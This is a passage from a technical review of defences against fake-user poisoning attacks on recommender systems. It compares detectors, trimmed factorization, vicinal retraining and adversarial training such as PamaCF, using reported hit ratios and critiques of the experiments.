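### Without examples of the attack

In practice, an operator rarely has hundreds of labelled fake users from the attack it is facing. According to the 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues, attacks that follow a fixed recipe become detectable once defenders work out the pattern, so attackers have moved to more adaptable methods.

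Zhang and colleagues, who designed the PamaCF defence described below, trained two detectors on labelled random-filler fake users and tested them against other attacks at 1 percent fake users. GraphRfi combines a graph network with a random forest, a classifier that pools many decision trees. For MF on Gowalla, it lowered RevAdv's HR@50 from 0.246 to 0.206 percent and the poison model's from 0.201 to 0.174 percent. These reductions are about the size of the standard deviations or smaller. Some real users also got worse recommendations, as the share of their held-out venues in the top 20 fell from 11.35 to 10.43 percent. LLM4Dec uses a language model and needs text about the items. On the news dataset MIND, it halved the bandwagon attack's hit ratio but reduced the poison model's only from 0.023 to 0.019 percent.

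Some detectors need no labels. One family uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns of variation in a table, to pick out accounts that resemble one another more than real people do. This works when all the fake users were made from one template, but optimized fake users can be more varied. On Last.fm, the poison model uses no filler item more than twice, so its accounts have almost nothing in common except the target. However, in a plot of 60 fake and 1,000 real MovieLens-1M users in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, RevAdv's accounts form tight clusters, while SharpAP's are scattered among the real ones.

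An operator can also monitor items instead of users. Almost every attack needs its fake users to rate the target item, and no choice of filler items hides those ratings. On Amazon Digital Music, adding 0.5 percent fake users gives an album with six ratings 44 new five-star ratings. An album that suddenly becomes popular would look similar, so the operator would need more evidence, such as when the ratings arrived. The signal is much weaker on dense data. On MovieLens-100K, 1 percent fake users add nine ratings, which are hard to notice on a film that already has 59.

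Recent detectors target attacks that use few accounts and imitate real users. *Meet trick with trick* (2025) presents METT and lists the lack of prior knowledge about real attacks as one of the main difficulties. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents STOP, which corrects for item popularity and rating habits, then builds a graph linking accounts that rated the same items, discounting overlaps that could be accidental. It next screens out real users with only weak links to possible attackers, and then learns a boundary around each of the two groups.

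Feng and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.34 percent in the detection rate over existing methods, and an average reduction of 2.75 percent in false alarms. The reduction in false alarms may matter more to an operator. If it means percentage points, a site with 11,534 users, as in the Yelp data, would wrongly flag about 317 fewer real people, while an attack of 0.5 percent has only 58 accounts. Fang and colleagues' results show that how much a better detection rate reduces the hit ratio depends on the size of the attack.

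### Factorization that ignores some ratings

The alternative is to leave the fake users in the data and limit their effect. Bhaskar Mehta and Wolfgang Nejdl developed an early method of this kind for MF in the late 2000s. It flags suspicious users with PCA, then lets their ratings shape their own vectors but not the item vectors, which removes them from $R_t$ in the item formula. A real person flagged by mistake still gets recommendations, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if flagged users were deleted.

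Cheng and Hurley's least trimmed squares (2010) needs no detector. It replaces MF's usual sum of squared errors with the sum of the $h$ smallest:

$$\min\ \sum_{k=1}^{h}e_{(k)}^2+\text{penalty},\qquad e_{(1)}^2\le e_{(2)}^2\le\cdots$$

Trimming is meant to remove fake ratings by ignoring the ratings that fit worst during training, but whether it does so depends on when it starts. In the two-group example with four fake users at $(1,0)$, suppose training drops the four ratings of the target with the largest errors. If trimming starts from the clean vector, the target's score with group A is 0.133. The fake ratings of 2 then have errors of 1.87, so training drops all four and the score stays at 0.133. If trimming starts after the model has fitted the fake ratings, the score is 1.2, and the two real A raters have the largest errors, 1.0 against 0.8 for the fake users. Training drops both of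 them and two fake users, the score rises to 1.33, and the same four ratings stay excluded, so trimming makes the attack stronger.

A five-star rating is also not much of an outlier. With Lam and Riedl's mean of 3.6 and standard deviation of 1.1, about a fifth of honest ratings are at least as far from the mean as five stars. Before the model has learned people's tastes, training would have to leave out roughly that share of the data to reliably exclude the fake ratings.

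*Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) compares several defences for MF with about 3 percent fake users and five unpopular targets. One is APR, a form of adversarial training explained below. Another is "robust MF", a 2017 method that changes the training objective to limit manipulation. The paper's own method, RVD, briefly retrains the model on the users most similar to a person before making that person's recommendations.

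| Defence | MovieLens-1M, HR@50: PGA | S-attack | Random fillers | Yelp, HR@500: PGA | S-attack | Random fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.982 | 0.975 |
| APR | 0.453 | 0.462 | 0.029 | 0.982 | 0.569 | 0.983 |
| Least trimmed squares | 0.197 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.553 | 0.966 | 0.009 |
| Robust MF | 0.214 | 0.166 | 0.212 | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.410 |
| RVD | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.148 | 0.170 | 0.185 |

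Least trimmed squares is an erratic defence. Its hit ratios across the seven attacks on MovieLens-1M are 0.197, 0.200, 0.400, 0.599, 0.671, 0.799 and 1.000. All but 0.671 are almost exact multiples of 0.2, so each of the five target items apparently reached either nearly everyone or nearly no one, as one would expect if trimming either removes an item's fake ratings or keeps them. Each result therefore rests on five yes-or-no outcomes, too few to rank the defences with any confidence.

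The undefended model is also an odd baseline. It puts unpopular films on the top-50 lists of nearly all users, and recommends the film held out for testing to only 6 to 8 percent of users. NSVD, a kind of MF that builds a user's vector from the items they have rated, is about twice as accurate on the same data. Even without a defence, the S-attack reaches only 7.9 percent of NSVD's users. Choosing a better model may therefore protect an operator more than some of the defences in the table.

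RVD does best on nearly every attack, and in the S-attack test on MovieLens-1M it raises accuracy from 0.063 to 0.093. It is slower, taking 0.056 seconds per user on Yelp instead of 0.007. The paper's guarantee that retraining removes the fake users' influence assumes a convex loss, which MF does not have. The method also relies on a person's nearest neighbours being real. With 3 percent fake users and the 12 neighbours used for MF on MovieLens-1M, a randomly chosen set of neighbours would include a fake user about a third of the time. An attacker who knew about RVD would try to place fake users among real users' nearest neighbours, as UNAttack already does against neighbourhood recommenders. The attackers in these tests know the data, the model and its parameters, but they do not design their fake users with the defence in mind.

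### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the loss for every user and makes no attempt to identify the fake ones. In the standard form, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), the operator minimizes

$$L(\Theta)+\lambda L(\Theta+\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\arg\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta).$$

At each step, training moves the latent vectors a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that most increases the loss, then updates the model so that it does well at both the original and the shifted vectors. The model has to rank the items people chose above others by a margin large enough that small shifts don't change the order. SharpAP uses the same construction for the attack.

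Zhang and colleagues prove that adversarial training helps in their single-item averaging model, even though the fake clicks remain in the loss and the extra term applies to them too. One more round of it leaves real users with fewer wrong predictions than one more round of ordinary training, with or without fake users. The result requires $\epsilon$ to stay below a limit that grows with the length of the user's vector. It concerns whether the model predicts a like or a dislike correctly, and doesn't directly cover top-$K$ lists.

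Their method, Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering (PamaCF), uses the limit to set a different shift for each user:

$$\epsilon_u=\rho\cdot\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|x_u\|-\overline{\|x\|}}{\overline{\|x\|}}\right),$$

where $\overline{\|x\|}$ is the average length of the users' vectors. A user with a vector of average length gets half of $\rho$, one with a vector twice as long gets 73 percent, and one with a vector near zero gets 27 percent. In their tests, $\rho$ worked best between 0.7 and 0.9.

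The attacks on three kinds of recommender used 1 percent fake users and five unpopular target items that were recommended to no one before the attack. The attacker did not know the victim's architecture or parameters. The table gives HR@50 on Gowalla in percent. The poison model is "DP Attack", published at the security conference NDSS.

| Victim | Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
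| MF | Random fillers | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| MF | Bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.064 |
| MF | Poison model | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| MF | RevAdv | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.079 |
| NeuMF | Random fillers | 0.404 | 0.094 | 0.074 |
| NeuMF | Bandwagon | 0.887 | 0.477 | 0.168 |
| NeuMF | Poison model | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| NeuMF | RevAdv | 0.210 | 0.426 | 0.186 |

PamaCF lowers the hit ratio in all eight rows, while APR raises it in four. With MF on Yelp, PamaCF lowers the hit ratio from 0.153 to 0.045 percent under the RevAdv attack and from 0.223 to 0.135 percent under the poison model attack. The paper gives PamaCF's average reduction in hit ratio relative to the best competing defence as 44.92 percent in one place and 49.92 percent in another. The reductions in its main table average 48.9 percent.

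These attacks were weak even without PamaCF. On Gowalla, 299 fake accounts reached 0.246 percent of the 29,858 real users, or about 73 people, and PamaCF reduced this to 24. The experiment doesn't show how well PamaCF would work against an attack that reaches a fifth of all users, as the S-attack does on star ratings.

PamaCF is least convincing as a defence against the optimized attacks on NeuMF. It lowers RevAdv's success only from 0.210 to 0.186 percent, a drop well within the standard deviation of 0.077. The poison model attack, designed for neural recommenders, was the weakest of the four on NeuMF, and the bandwagon attack did nineteen times better. PamaCF's largest gains for NeuMF are therefore against the simple rule-based attacks.

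PamaCF seems to improve recommendations, while most defences make them worse. With PamaCF and no attack, the share of held-out items that MF puts in the top 20 rises from 11.35 to 13.48 percent on Gowalla, from 3.76 to 4.18 percent on Yelp and from 1.20 to 1.30 percent on MIND. For NeuMF on Gowalla, it rises from 9.93 to 10.26 percent.

Part of this gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline, because the undefended models were probably not trained as well as they could have been on clean data. When RevAdv's fake users enter the Gowalla data, plain MF's NDCG@20, an accuracy measure that gives more credit to items near the top of the list, rises from 7.16 to 8.19 percent. Fake users shouldn't make a recommender more accurate. The same thing happens with the graph-based LightGCN, whose NDCG@20 without a defense is 8.27 percent on clean data and 10.10 percent on poisoned data. PamaCF therefore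 improves LightGCN's NDCG@20 by 24 percent on clean data but by only 1 percent under the poison model's attack.

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (April 2026) tests newer attacks against PamaCF, PCA detection and adversarial poisoning training (APT), in which the operator adds its own fake users to make the model more robust. On MovieLens-1M, with attacks on a chosen group of users, all three defences reduced the attacks' success. SharpAP, the paper's attack, still achieved higher hit ratios than the other attacks under each defence.

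SharpAP does not account for the defence in use, but an attacker who knew that the operator used PamaCF could train the surrogate with the same adversarial loss and optimize the fake users against that surrogate. For MF, this adds one term to the inner training problem and requires extra gradient computations in every step. None of the published tests of PamaCF described here includes such an attacker, so the hit ratios measure its performance only against attackers who don't expect it.
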